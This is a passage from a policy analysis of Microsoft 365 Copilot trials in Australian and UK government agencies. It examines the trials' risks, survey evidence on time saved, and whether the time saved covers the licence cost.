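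Blind and visually impaired staff had a worse experience because Copilot did not work well with JAWS, a program many of them use to read the screen aloud or send the text to a Braille display. Problems with JAWS made up 16% of the entries in the trial's issues register. Puthucode replied that Microsoft's updates during the trial had included better compatibility with such tools, but he did not say which faults Microsoft had fixed. In October the DTA still listed JAWS among the integration challenges, while noting that such integrations were outside the trial's scope.

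### Exposed files

The most concrete risk in the trial came from loose access permissions. Copilot follows the permissions an agency has already set, and at some agencies these let participants come across sensitive documents that they should not have been able to open. If someone saves a file of staff complaints in a folder that the whole department can read, it may go unnoticed for years. Copilot searches every file the user has permission to read, so it can bring up the complaints in answer to an ordinary question.

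One agency representative told the DTA that this was a governance and data management issue, "not a Copilot issue". That fairly describes the cause, but Copilot makes old mistakes in an agency's permissions easier to find, so installing it before fixing them increases the agency's risk. Puthucode's claim that Copilot protects sensitive information without adding to the risk is plausible only for agencies whose permissions are already in order.

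Some agencies mark classified material with sensitivity labels from Janusseal, a non-Microsoft product. Copilot did not recognise these labels, and interviewees also feared that this could give staff access to restricted information. Microsoft told the DTA that this was a labelling issue, not a security issue, that Copilot had a built-in safeguard, and that a more permanent fix was coming. The DTA reports no test of the safeguard.

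Microsoft also assured agencies that it stored their data in Australia and did not use it to train models. Participants varied in how much they understood or believed this. Some agencies banned sensitive information from Copilot, while others allowed it.

### Records, consent and disclosure

Copilot needs a transcript to summarise a meeting, and a transcript is a far fuller record than ordinary minutes. Focus group participants asked whether the public could obtain transcripts under freedom of information law, which gives people a right to request government documents. Two feared that colleagues would speak less openly if the public could, and two feared that the software might attribute a remark to the wrong person. The DTA did not answer the legal question. It noted that the state of Victoria treats material created with AI as public records, which means agencies there must manage it properly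 but doesn't determine whether they must release it.

Three participants worried about pressure to accept transcription if it became the norm. Some agencies did not permit transcription, one of Copilot's most popular uses.

Staff were also unsure what to tell the public. For example, they did not know whether they needed a customer's consent before using that person's details in Copilot to draft a reply. Five focus group participants wanted the government to disclose when it had used AI to produce content. Others thought a disclaimer would make staff careless, since they could blame the software for mistakes. All agreed that the user is ultimately accountable, but responsibility is less clear when the user did not know the source file was sensitive, or when someone else approved the document.

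### Jobs, skills, bias, dependence and energy

The evidence for the longer-term risks is weaker. It consists mainly of remarks by a few participants, which are enough to identify a problem but not to show how likely or widespread it is.

- **Jobs:** Two focus group participants feared that job losses would fall on particular roles and groups. Interviewees noted that women hold most administrative jobs in the APS, and that entry-level jobs of this kind are a way into the service for women and marginalised groups.
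- **Skills:** Two participants thought that staff would lose writing skills and knowledge of their subject. Two others accepted some loss, because judging a text would become more important than taking notes.
- **Cultural bias:** One participant found that Copilot favoured western thinking. Others saw it misspell First Nations names and places.
- **Dependence on one vendor:** Two participants thought that agencies might stay with Copilot even if better products appeared, because it fits so easily into their existing Microsoft licences.
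- **Environment:** One participant expected wider use to increase the APS's carbon footprint. The DTA cites research on the energy that image generators use, but it did not estimate Copilot's own consumption.

Puthucode's prediction of a net gain in jobs does not address the concern about who would lose out. The total could rise while clerical jobs disappear, and the new jobs might need different qualifications or be outside the public service. On skills and the environment, he wrote only that Microsoft was "thinking deeply" about the impacts of technology.

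On bias, Lucy Poole of the DTA told Information Age that it was important to keep "a human in the loop". A reviewer who knows the place can catch a misspelt name, but is less likely to notice that an answer leaves out a whole perspective, because nothing on the page looks wrong. Responding to the concern about vendors, a DTA spokesperson said that Copilot's benefits were limited to specific features and uses. But a product can be hard to replace even if people depend on it for only a few tasks.

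### The eight recommendations

The DTA recommended that agencies or the APS as a whole:

1. choose AI products that suit their systems and intended uses
2. configure systems, permissions and processes so that AI can operate safely
3. provide specialised training, including in how to write prompts
4. appoint "champions" to encourage adoption
5. give clear guidance on consent, disclaimers and accountability
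6. analyse how different groups work, to find further uses
7. share useful examples across government
8. monitor the effects of AI, including on the workforce.

The second and fifth address the risks for which the trial found the strongest evidence, and agencies could follow both recommendations whichever product they chose. The DTA did not recommend for or against buying Copilot. It also did not ask agencies to measure the time saved against a comparison group, although several of its recommendations are meant to increase the use of AI.

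## What did individual agencies find?

Several agencies ran their own evaluations of Copilot. They mostly agreed with the DTA that it helps with meetings, summaries and routine writing, and that people have to edit its output. The Treasury's findings differed most clearly. Fewer than half of its participants said they worked faster, and most of the managers surveyed saw no change in their staff's efficiency.

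### How the Treasury ran its trial

The Treasury waited until after the May 2024 Budget to start its trial, so that installing Copilot would not disrupt Budget work. It then gave 218 staff access for 14 weeks, from 20 May to 23 August. Only about six of those weeks overlapped with the DTA's trial, so the Australian Centre for Evaluation (ACE), the Treasury unit that had helped plan the DTA's evaluation, studied the department separately. Its report is the Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025).

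All the participants had applied for a place. They had to attend an introductory session, audit the access permissions on their shared files and score at least 80% in a knowledge test. The audit dealt in advance with the kind of file exposure that other agencies discovered during their trials.

ACE collected several kinds of evidence:

- a survey before the trial, with 153 responses
- a survey after it, with 136 responses
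- five short surveys during the trial, with 61 to 131 responses each
- a survey of participants' managers, which 49 of 124 answered
- four focus groups of four to eight people
- case studies and a log of technical problems.

The number of responses to the final survey is unclear. ACE gives 136 in its summary of methods, but in an appendix it reports 164, of which 150 were complete and verifiable. This does not affect most of the before-and-after comparisons, which cover the 100 people ACE could match across both surveys by email address.

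### High hopes and moderate use

Before the trial, 85% of the matched group expected Copilot to make them faster. Afterwards 49% said it had, 22% disagreed and the rest were neutral. Other hopes fell too:

| Matched respondents (100 people) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot improves the speed of my work | 85% | 49% |
| Copilot improves the quality of my work | 46% | 39% |
| More than a quarter of my workload could be, or was, done more effectively | 94% | 41% |
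| Negative about using Copilot at the Treasury | 0% | 21% |

The third row exaggerates the disappointment. ACE first asked how much work people could do more effectively with "automation", without naming Copilot, and only asked about Copilot's automation in the second questionnaire. People answering the first could have been thinking of other tools, such as spreadsheet macros.

More people (61%) said that Copilot had reduced the time they spent on low-value or low-priority tasks than said it had made them faster. These answers are compatible, because a policy analyst who no longer types up minutes may still take just as long to do the analysis. The results by task are consistent with this, since 59% reported at least a moderate improvement in summarising and 55% in preparing minutes, compared with 46% for first drafts and 45% for searching.

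Participants used Copilot less than ACE anticipated. In the final survey, 22% said they used it at least four or five times a week, including 10% who used it more than once a day. People struggled to find prompts that worked, and some gave up after receiving inaccurate answers. Others found that Copilot could not work across several applications or handle PDFs. Many compared it unfavourably with ChatGPT or Claude, partly because the Treasury's security settings limited its access to the internet. The department had recruited 42 "champions" to help their colleagues, but many took little part.

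A Microsoft representative told the Treasury that people could need up to 12 weeks to learn to use Copilot effectively, which was nearly the whole trial. The share who felt at least fairly competent rose from 30% to 48%. But in the short surveys, the share who used Copilot less than once a week or not at all also rose, from 24% in the second survey to 40% in the fifth. Over the same period, the number of responses fell from 131 to 68, while the number of infrequent users stayed at about 30. Some people may have been losing interest, but the share may also have risen because regular users stopped answering.

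ACE suspected that its main surveys had the opposite bias, which would make the 49% too high. The trial's coordinators had noticed that people with poor experiences stopped reading messages about the trial, so those people were probably less likely to answer the final survey.

ACE also had no comparison group, so it couldn't separate Copilot's effects from other changes. For example, staff satisfaction with their current roles rose from 69% to 83% during the trial, but the first survey opened the week after the Budget, and staff may have just recovered from a busy period. When ACE asked directly about workload stress, 61% said Copilot had made no difference.

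### What the managers saw

ACE surveyed managers to get a more objective view of the work. Most saw no effect:

| Managers' ratings of participating staff (49 managers) | No impact |
|---|---|
| Timeliness of work | 80% |
| Quality of work | 65% |
| Efficiency of work | 59% |
| Work processes | 59% |
| Knowledge management (such as minutes and finding documents) | 55% |

Few managers thought Copilot had done harm. The charts in the Australian Treasury report show that 41% of managers saw a positive impact on work processes and none saw a negative one. Among participants, 63% reported a positive impact on their own processes. The DTA's managers were more positive than the Treasury's, but they were using Copilot themselves.

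ACE concluded that individuals had benefited but that the gains were not yet noticeable across whole teams. However, it asked managers only about their staff in the trial. There were 124 managers for 218 participants, or fewer than two participants each on average. Managers were not averaging Copilot users with colleagues who had no licence, so this does not explain why the gains were not noticeable.

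A better explanation may be that many of the savings were too small for managers to notice. Someone who spends fifteen minutes less writing up a meeting will welcome the time, but their manager will hardly see the difference in a week's work. Deadlines also hide savings, because a briefing due on Thursday usually arrives on Thursday, however long it took to write. This may be why even fewer managers saw an effect on timeliness than on efficiency.

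ACE suggests that effects on finished work are hard to trace partly because drafts are later revised. Revision could also offset the time Copilot saves. Suppose a briefing takes its author and reviewers ten hours in total, and Copilot cuts the first draft from three hours to two. The total falls by only a tenth, and by less if reviewers spend longer correcting the draft. The manager also sees the briefing but not the hours spent on it, so an author who finishes early and moves on to other work may look no more efficient than before.

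Participants may instead have overestimated their savings, or forgotten to subtract the time they spent writing prompts and checking answers. ACE's data cannot rule this out, because ACE did not time tasks or count documents. The managers' answers are also weak evidence that Copilot had no effect. The questionnaire had no "don't know" option, so managers who didn't know would probably have chosen "no impact", and 60% of managers did not reply.

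The Treasury could settle the question by recording how long similar briefings take in teams with and without Copilot. ACE similarly recommended that the department use objective data where possible and test generative AI in an experiment once the product had matured. ACE estimated that a mid-level employee would have to redirect about 13 minutes a week to higher-value work to cover the cost of the licence, but it did not estimate the average time saved.

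### The procurement example

The largest saving in the Treasury report comes from a participant who had to compare quotes from three service providers. Done by hand, this took six to seven hours. The participant collated the documents, reviewed each package and summarised it against every criterion in a template. With Copilot, the participant:

1. pointed it to the providers' documents and the evaluation template
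2. asked for an assessment with pros and cons for each criterion
3. cross-checked the results and made changes where necessary.

The task took less than an hour with Copilot, and the participant estimated that this saved about six hours. Copilot would plausibly do well at this task because the work involves a lot of text, fixed criteria and the same steps for each bidder.

This is still a success that a participant chose to report. ACE gave all participants a slide template and invited them to describe how they had used Copilot, but only a limited number did. People whose attempts had failed had less reason to fill in a slide. If ten people tried Copilot on a procurement and one saved six hours while the others saved nothing, the average saving would be 36 minutes, but the six-hour case might be the only one ACE heard about.

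The daily saving also depends on how often someone compares quotes. It would be about 18 minutes per working day for someone who does it once a month and about six for someone who does it once a quarter. The participant also estimated both task times, and some sets of quotes are harder to compare than others.

The example does not show whether the faster assessment was as good. Part of the original six or seven hours went on reading the packages, and a person who checks Copilot's summary against selected passages may miss a condition that the summary left out, which could decide who wins the contract in a procurement. ACE does not report that anyone repeated the comparison by hand.

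Some case studies described benefits other than saving time. A speechwriter who used Copilot to summarise policy documents still read them and was "yet to achieve any time savings", but valued a second opinion on which points mattered. Another participant used it to catch up on an important meeting after parental leave without asking colleagues to explain it.

### CSIRO's surveys and interviews

CSIRO, the national science agency, gave Copilot to 300 staff for six months from January 2024. It chose them from volunteers to cover a range of jobs, including researchers, lawyers and finance staff. *Survey Insights on M365 Copilot Adoption* (Bano, Zowghi and colleagues, 2024) reports 244 responses to a survey before the trial and 177 to one after it, although its results cover 171.

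Before the trial, 86% of respondents expected Copilot to save them time on repetitive tasks. Afterwards, 37% agreed that it saved them time, another 37% somewhat agreed, and 5% disagreed. Fewer thought it made them more productive, with 21% agreeing and 37% somewhat agreeing, compared with the 78% who had expected it to.

Among respondents, 64% said Copilot had a positive effect on writing emails and documents, 60% on time spent on administrative tasks and 58% on finding information. Only 33% reported a benefit for innovation and creativity, and 32% for staying up to date. At one point, Bano and colleagues contradict their own percentages by presenting staying up to date as a clear benefit and emails as an area for improvement.

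The share of people raising ethical concerns rose from 10% (24 people) before the trial to 18% (31 people) afterwards, when another 29 were unsure. Some worried that Copilot could find documents without their creators' knowledge. CSIRO's researchers attributed the fear of unauthorised access to a misunderstanding, because Copilot was showing people files they already had permission to open.

Users were more critical in interviews. Bano, Zowghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Qualitative Study of User Perception of M365 AI Copilot*, analysed interviews of about an hour with 27 of the 300 users. Only six felt Copilot had met their expectations. The others found it somewhat useful or were significantly let down, and they often lost the time they saved to checking and correcting its output. One said it "took longer than just doing things manually". Several were annoyed that it defaulted to American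 spelling, and one found it favoured particular journal publishers and international sources over local ones.

Staff from CSIRO's IT department, which ran the trial, conducted the interviews and removed identifying details before the researchers saw the transcripts. The answers suggest that few users withheld criticism of Copilot, although they were talking to the people who had supplied it.

The interviews are consistent with the survey, because a person can save some time with Copilot and still be disappointed, particularly if they had hoped, as some did, for something as capable as ChatGPT. The researchers also selected 40 invitees to cover different roles, and 27 accepted, so six out of 27 is not a reliable estimate for all 300 users.

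### The tax office, Home Affairs and the industry department

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA)'s *Appendix E* lists four agency reports used in its evaluation, from CSIRO, the Australian Taxation Office, the Department of Home Affairs and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The last three appear to be internal documents. The DTA quotes a few of their findings without giving sample sizes or explaining how the agencies measured the results, so these findings are weaker evidence than the Treasury and CSIRO studies.

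The DTA reported that the tax office saved the largest share of time on preparing meeting minutes, summarising and preparing slides. It saved the most time on data visualisation, where Copilot cut nearly an hour each time someone did the task. A long task can save more time than a short one even if Copilot cuts a smaller share of it. Because the hour is a saving per task, it cannot be compared directly with the DTA's daily averages. It also does not show that Copilot was good at analysing data, since making a chart is only one part of that work.

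Home Affairs called its report *Copilot Hackathon*, which suggests a short event to try the software. Participants thought Copilot might save time on transcribing meetings, taking minutes and recording action items, but the DTA gives no figures. The department also found Copilot's references to its sources unreliable. A security restriction prevented Home Affairs from continuing the trial on its network, which is rated for information classified as Protected, according to another agency's brief published by Right to Know, a website for freedom of information requests.

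In the industry department, 60% of participants reported making a moderate to significant number of edits. The figure does not separate moderate from heavy editing or show how long the editing took. If a letter takes an hour to write without Copilot, a Copilot draft saves time only if editing it takes less than an hour.

Even so, the department's staff seem to have liked the tool. The DTA cites a figure of 96% among the department's participants as evidence that users in other evaluations also wanted to keep Copilot. If both percentages describe the same respondents, at least 56% of them wanted to keep a tool whose output they had to edit substantially. They may have found it easier to start from a flawed draft than from a blank page.

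### Where the agencies agree and differ

The three evaluations with published survey results differ on both speed and quality:

| Final survey | Whole of government | Treasury | CSIRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 831 | 136 | 171 |
| Copilot made work faster or saved time | 69% | 49% | 74% |
| Copilot improved quality | 61% | 39% | 64% (emails and documents only) |

Some of the gap may come from differences in the answer options. CSIRO's 74% includes people who "somewhat agreed", and without them it would be 37%. The DTA also counted people who agreed somewhat. The Treasury's questionnaire had no such option, so mildly positive participants had to choose between "agree" and "neither agree nor disagree".

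Expectations of speed fell sharply at the Treasury but barely changed in the DTA's results, from 75% before to 74% after. The timing of the first survey may explain the difference. The Treasury's survey opened on the first day of its trial, while the DTA's opened two months after the first agencies received their licences, when some respondents had probably already lowered their expectations.

The Treasury's security restrictions and the demands of its work are more likely causes of its weaker results than an older version of Copilot. Microsoft switched to a newer model in May 2024, so the Treasury's staff had it for most or all of their trial, while many of the DTA's participants had spent months with the old model.

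The DTA writes that users in its own and the agencies' evaluations "consistently" reported improvements in summarising, writing first drafts and searching. The evidence is strongest for summaries, including summaries of meetings, and weaker for searching. CSIRO's staff were fairly positive about finding information, but the DTA's account of the tax office and Home Affairs mentions no gain in searching, and fewer than half of the Treasury's respondents saw even a moderate improvement.

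These reports are also less independent than their number suggests, because staff at CSIRO, the tax office and the industry department took part in the DTA's trial. The industry department supplied more responses to the trial's final survey than any other agency. The Treasury's results are a better check on the DTA's because they come from a largely separate period. They support the DTA's findings about summaries and minutes, but give less support to its findings on how much faster people worked.

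## Does the time saved pay for the licence?

The time saved probably does pay for the licence among staff who use Copilot regularly. A licence costs little compared with a public servant's salary, and the Treasury's evaluators estimated that a mid-level employee would cover the cost by moving about 13 minutes a week to more valuable work. But they did not measure the time saved, so they could not tell whether staff had reached that threshold. The threshold also rises quickly once an agency counts training, checking and rarely used licences.

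### Where the 13 minutes come from

ACE, the Treasury's evaluation unit, gives the estimate three times in the Australian Treasury report, each time for an employee at APS 6, but never gives the price, salary or hours behind it. The usual formula for a break-even time of this kind is:

Break-even minutes per week = yearly licence cost ÷ (hourly staff cost × weeks worked) × 60

A reconstruction for 2024 needs five assumptions:

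- **Licence:** A$44.90 a month, or A$538.80 a year, excluding GST. iTnews' *DTA negotiates Copilot access in next Microsoft agreement* gave this as Microsoft's advertised price in August 2024.
- **Salary:** A$108,443, the midpoint of the APS 6 range (A$98,072 to A$118,813) that the Treasury (2024) set in its enterprise agreement from March that year.
- **Hours:** 37.5 a week, or 1,950 paid hours a year, which makes an hour cost A$55.61.
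- **Weeks worked:** 46, after four weeks of annual leave and about two of public holidays and other absences.
- **Other staff costs:** none, so an hour costs only the base salary.

The result is 538.80 ÷ (55.61 × 46) × 60 = 12.6 minutes, which rounds to 13. It ranges from 14.0 minutes at the bottom of the pay scale to 11.5 at the top. Pay also varies between agencies, and the midpoint of the lower APS 6 rates in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Salary rates in the DTA Enterprise Agreement 2024-2027* (2024) gives 13.7 minutes.

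ACE may have used different inputs, because other combinations also give about 13 minutes. For example, a salary of A$94,300, the bottom of the Treasury's previous APS 6 scale, gives 12.9 minutes when calculated over a full 52 weeks. iTnews' *Treasury M365 Copilot review estimates 13-minute efficiency gain* quoted that older scale when it reported the estimate.

Two of the assumptions probably make the threshold too high. Employers pay superannuation and other costs on top of salary, and if these add a quarter to the cost of an hour, the threshold falls from 12.6 minutes to 10.1. The government also negotiated a 15% discount for the trial, which on its own would lower the threshold to 10.7 minutes, but iTnews noted that the final price is unclear.

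### The same calculation for 2026

Microsoft's *Flexible Copilot plans for every organization* still lists the licence at A$44.90 a month, paid yearly and excluding GST. Treasury salaries have risen by about 7% since 2024, so the threshold has fallen slightly.

| Treasury APS 6 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence per year | A$538.80 | A$538.80 |
| Midpoint salary | A$108,443 | A$116,391 |
| Cost of an hour | A$55.61 | A$59.69 |
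| Break-even time per week | 12.6 minutes | 11.8 minutes |
| Range across the pay scale | 11.5 to 14.0 | 10.7 to 13.0 |

Agencies may pay less than the advertised price. A DTA official told CRN Australia that the government's new agreement with Microsoft includes discounts on Copilot (*Microsoft and Digital Transformation Agency ink 5 year volume sourcing deal*). Each 10% off the price would lower the threshold by a little over a minute.

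Rank makes a bigger difference. On the Treasury's 2026 pay scales, someone starting at APS 3 would have to redirect about 18 minutes a week to cover the licence, while an EL 2 manager at the top of the scale would have to redirect 7. But EL 2 staff in the DTA's survey reported smaller savings than junior staff on most tasks.

Copilot Chat comes at no additional cost with an eligible Microsoft 365 plan, so to pay for itself, the paid licence has to save a staff member about 12 minutes a week more than Copilot Chat does. If the free tool saves someone 20 minutes a week and the paid one saves 30, the licence adds only 10 minutes, which is not enough to cover its cost.

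### Occasional users, extra costs and lost minutes

The examples below start from the 2026 threshold of 11.8 minutes. The savings, training hours, support costs and checking times are illustrative, because no agency has published measurements of them.

An agency pays for every licence, whether or not the holder opens Copilot. About a third of participants in the DTA's trial used it daily. If only they saved time, each would have to save 3 × 11.8 = 35 minutes a week to cover three licences. That assumption is pessimistic, since most of the others used Copilot at least a few times a week. If each of the others saved five minutes a week, the daily users would need to save 25 minutes each.

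A Microsoft representative said learning Copilot could take 12 weeks. If users saved no time in those weeks, they would need to save 16 minutes in each of the remaining 34 weeks to cover the first year's licence.

Training can cost almost as much as the licence. If each user spends eight hours on courses and practice in the first year, at A$59.69 an hour, training costs A$478 per user and adds 10.4 minutes to the weekly threshold. If the agency also assigns half an APS 6 position to access permissions, security and user support for 275 licences, the number the Treasury bought, that adds A$212 per licence, or 4.6 minutes. These costs bring the threshold to 26.8 minutes. Training costs should fall after the first year, and a large department could spread the security work over more licences.

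Time spent checking Copilot's output must be subtracted from the time it saves. A user who spends 15 minutes a week checking would have to save 41.8 minutes before checking to end up with the 26.8 needed to cover the licence fee.

Some of the time left over may not go into useful work. If half of it is lost in gaps between meetings, the basic threshold doubles from 11.8 to about 24 minutes. The DTA's 40% figure for higher-value work is a share of people, not minutes, so it doesn't show how much of the time goes into useful work.

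| Illustration for 2026 | Minutes each user who saves time must save per week |
|---|---|
| Licence cost only, and everyone saves time | 12 |
| Only half the saved time becomes useful work | 24 |
| Training and support added | 27 |
| Only a third of licence holders save any time | 35 |
| Training, support and 15 minutes of checking added | 42 |
| All of these together | 176 |

The last row is (26.8 × 3 ÷ 0.5) + 15, or about 176 minutes a week, which is about 35 minutes per working day. Because only a third of licence holders save time in this case, the average across all of them is about 59 minutes a week. An agency that multiplies the saving reported by active users by its total number of licences will overstate the benefit.

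In its article on the Treasury estimate, iTnews pointed out that Copilot would pay for itself many times over in agencies where staff save the hour a day reported by the DTA. That hour adds up to five hours a week, which is about 25 times the basic threshold but only 1.7 times the threshold in the last row. The hour is also self-reported and is not a reliable daily total.

### Did Treasury staff save enough?

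ACE wrote that the benefits were "likely to offset the licence costs" and that the survey and case studies provided some evidence that participants had already saved enough time to cover those costs.

The time saved plausibly pays for the licence for many individual users. At 2024 rates, an APS 6 employee needs to save less than ten hours a year to cover it, so two procurement comparisons like the one that saved a participant about six hours would be enough. The return is less certain for the department as a whole. About half of the matched respondents did not say that Copilot had made them faster, and some people in the trial found that getting a usable answer took longer than doing the task themselves. ACE could not calculate a return because it did not collect the minutes gained or lost by either group.

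The Digital Transformation Agency says that it did not assess costs against benefits in its whole-of-government evaluation, and that agencies may do so for themselves.

Agencies can still use the estimate to decide who should have a licence. ACE recommended prioritising staff who could show they were likely to benefit. In the example where only a third of holders save time, an agency that did not renew the other licences would lower the threshold for the remaining users from 35 minutes to 12. To do this, it would only need to find out who uses Copilot, not measure how much time they save.

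### Time freed and money saved

If Copilot saves a public servant 13 minutes a week, the department still pays the same salary, plus the licence. It spends less only if it hires fewer people or buys less, for example by using contractors for fewer hours. It can also use the saved time to produce more on the same budget, which lowers the cost of each briefing or decision but not total spending.

Savings of this size are hard to turn into fewer jobs. A full-time week has 2,250 minutes, so 173 people would each have to save 13 minutes a week to free the equivalent of one position. Their licences would cost about A$93,000 a year at the advertised price. The department would still need all 173 people, and would have to reorganise their work before it could leave a position unfilled.

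In one of the Treasury's case studies, an employee who prepared media summaries had Copilot put the news items into a standard format, which left more time to comment on the ones that might affect policy. The whole task took no longer than before. The department did not save money, but it may have received a more useful summary. It would have to put a value on the better commentary to count it as a return on the licence.

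In *Fed gov pays to access at least six AI suites*, iTnews counted about 29,000 paid Copilot licences across 67 federal entities in August 2026. At the advertised price, these would cost A$15.6 million a year, as much as the salaries of about 134 APS 6 employees. Discounts probably make the actual bill smaller.

### What the trial cost

The usual figure for the trial's cost, more than A$1.2 million, is a minimum. InnovationAus' *Cost of APS-wide Microsoft Copilot trial grows* reported that A$1.2 million was the original costing and that the trial had exceeded it before it ended. The DTA refused to reveal the price, calling it commercial in confidence. Information Age's *Government defends Microsoft AI Copilot deal* reported that the DTA's chief executive, Chris Fechner, confirmed the 15% discount to the Senate committee but gave no total.

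None of these reports explains what the A$1.2 million covers, but it is probably mostly licences. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) bought them and distributed them to other agencies, according to its *Copilot evaluation briefing* (2024). With 15% off the advertised price, six months of Copilot would cost A$229 per user. That comes to A$1.3 million for 5,765 licences, the DTA's lowest count, and A$1.8 million for 7,769, its highest. Licences alone could therefore have cost more than A$1.2 million.

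If so, the figure leaves out the time that public servants spent on the trial. If each of 5,765 users had spent just four hours on training and surveys, that time would have cost another A$1.3 million at the Treasury's midpoint APS 6 rate for 2024.

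## Do other studies find the same gains?

Other studies find that Copilot saves time, but their averages are mostly well below an hour a day. Civil servants in a large UK trial estimated that they saved 26 minutes a day. In a randomised experiment at 66 companies, workers who received Copilot spent about 15 minutes a day less on email than those who did not, but spent just as long in meetings. Danish employment records show no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or working hours by the end of 2024.

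### The UK's 26 minutes

The UK government ran a trial about three times the size of Australia's. In *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), the Government Digital Service reports that 20,000 staff in 12 organisations took part between 30 September and 31 December 2024. In a survey towards the end, 7,115 users estimated that Copilot saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. The trial had no comparison group, so this figure has the same basic weakness as the Australian one.

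Part of the gap between 26 minutes and an hour comes from how the two surveys asked about time saved. UK respondents estimated their total saving for the day, choosing from options that ran from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The Government Digital Service took the midpoint of each range and counted "more than an hour" as 60 minutes, so the average could not have exceeded an hour. The Australian survey had no such ceiling, since respondents could report more than four hours for each of nine tasks.

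The UK respondents also estimated the time they saved on particular tasks, including 24 minutes on drafting documents, 19 on presentations and 9 on communication tasks such as scheduling meetings. These three alone add up to 52 minutes, twice the figure for the whole day. As in the Australian survey, savings on separate tasks cannot be summed into a daily total.

The people who answered the survey were also more likely to use Copilot than licence holders in general. In Microsoft's usage data, which covered 14,500 participants, about 20% of licence holders did not use Copilot in a 30-day period. Only 2% of survey respondents said they had not used it at all. If a fifth of licence holders saved no time and the rest saved as much as the respondents who used Copilot, the average saving would fall from 26 minutes to about 21.

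The Government Digital Service projected that users could save 13 working days a year, but acknowledged that it could not identify how they had spent the time saved. The projection also relied on self-reported savings, and a bigger survey would not solve either problem. The National Health Service's pilot with 30,000 staff, which preceded a rollout to 505,000 in 2026, relied on self-reported savings too.

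### Comparing users with non-users

The DWP surveyed staff without Copilot as well as those with it. In February and March 2025, it received answers from 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users about the time they spent on eight routine tasks. It then used regression, a statistical method, to adjust for measured differences between the groups, including rank, age, type of job and interest in AI.

The department describes the result as a saving of 19 minutes a day, but this is an average over the eight tasks, not their total:

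(26 + 25 + 24 + 20 + 19 + 17 + 15 + 9) ÷ 8 = 19.4 minutes

Someone who did all eight tasks and saved the estimated time on each would gain 155 minutes a day. That is hard to believe, since only 30% of the department's users said Copilot saved them more than an hour. The closest Australian equivalent to the 19 minutes is the average of about 42 minutes across the nine tasks in the DTA's survey, but the comparison is loose because the task lists differ and the DTA asked people to estimate savings directly.

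The estimate also depends heavily on what the analysts adjusted for. It was 10 minutes with no adjustments, and between 10 and 12 after adjusting for business area, rank, gender, age, job and health. It rose to 19 only when they also adjusted for interest in AI.

The department suggests that people who are keen on AI may already spend longer on these tasks, which would hide some of Copilot's effect. That is possible, but the survey measured interest months after users got Copilot. If using Copilot made them more interested in AI, adjusting for interest could distort the estimate. Because of this problem, which the DWP acknowledges, "10 to 19 minutes per task" is a fairer summary than 19.

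Some of the task results are also odd. The estimated saving was 19 minutes on scheduling meetings but only 9 on transcribing or summarising them, although summarising was among Copilot's main uses. Copilot users may have had jobs that involved less scheduling. The regression adjusted for broad job categories, but not for every difference between people's work.

Users also rated the quality of their work about half a point higher than non-users did on a seven-point scale. This gap barely changed whichever adjustments the department made, so it is steadier than the time estimate, but it still measures people's satisfaction with their own work. The trial covered only central office staff, so, like the Australian survey, it offers little guidance on frontline services.

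### Diaries and a stopwatch

For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), another UK department, the Department for Business and Trade, analysed 300 one-week diaries from a pilot with 1,000 licences that ran from October to December 2024. For each use of Copilot, participants recorded, while the work was still fresh in their minds, how long the task took and how long they thought it would have taken without the tool.

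The department then made two corrections that the Australian evaluators did not. If someone had not used Copilot's output, it counted the time they spent as a loss. It did the same if they had done the task only because they had Copilot. Half an hour spent making an image that nobody needed would therefore count as minus half an hour. The corrections made a large difference:

| Task (average hours saved per use) | Before corrections | After corrections |
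|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Searching for information | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

The second correction may be too harsh, because extra analysis can be worth the time it takes. The first is harder to dispute, because a discarded draft saves no time.

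Several of these savings are close to an hour, but each is for a single use. In Microsoft's usage data, users averaged 72 Copilot actions over 63 working days, or just over one a day, and many would have been small jobs such as emails. A person who drafts one document a week and saves 1.3 hours on it gains about 16 minutes per working day.

The department also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. A researcher timed them, and an analyst marked the results out of five without knowing who had used Copilot.

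| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Making a PowerPoint slide | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Each group had only two or three people, so one fast reader could change a result. Still, the pattern matches the Australian trial, where Copilot did well with text and poorly in Excel. The slide task shows why speed alone can mislead. Copilot users finished almost eight minutes sooner, but the recorded times don't include the corrections their slides would have needed.

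The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity. Measuring productivity was not a key aim, and the department collected little data on it, so the finding does not show that productivity stayed the same. Six colleagues without Copilot licences noticed no improvement in the work of those who had them. Most managers in the Australian Treasury's trial similarly saw no change in efficiency.

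This pilot was also a small test of whether volunteers exaggerate Copilot's benefits. The department gave about 70% of its licences to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff, and found no significant difference in satisfaction between the two groups. But only 18% of the diaries, about 54, came from the randomly chosen staff. Volunteers were roughly twice as likely to return a diary, so the comparison may have missed randomly chosen staff who had no interest in Copilot. It also covered only satisfaction, not time saved.

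On accessibility, the department compared groups of staff statistically, while the Australian evaluators only discussed participants' comments. Neurodiverse staff were more satisfied with Copilot than others and more likely to recommend it. This evidence is fairly weak, because only three of the department's 14 comparisons involving health conditions and disabilities passed a 10% significance test, and chance alone would produce one or two. The department's interviews were more persuasive. For example, one participant with a hearing disability said they could relax in meetings because they could use Copilot to find anything they had missed.

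### The randomised experiment

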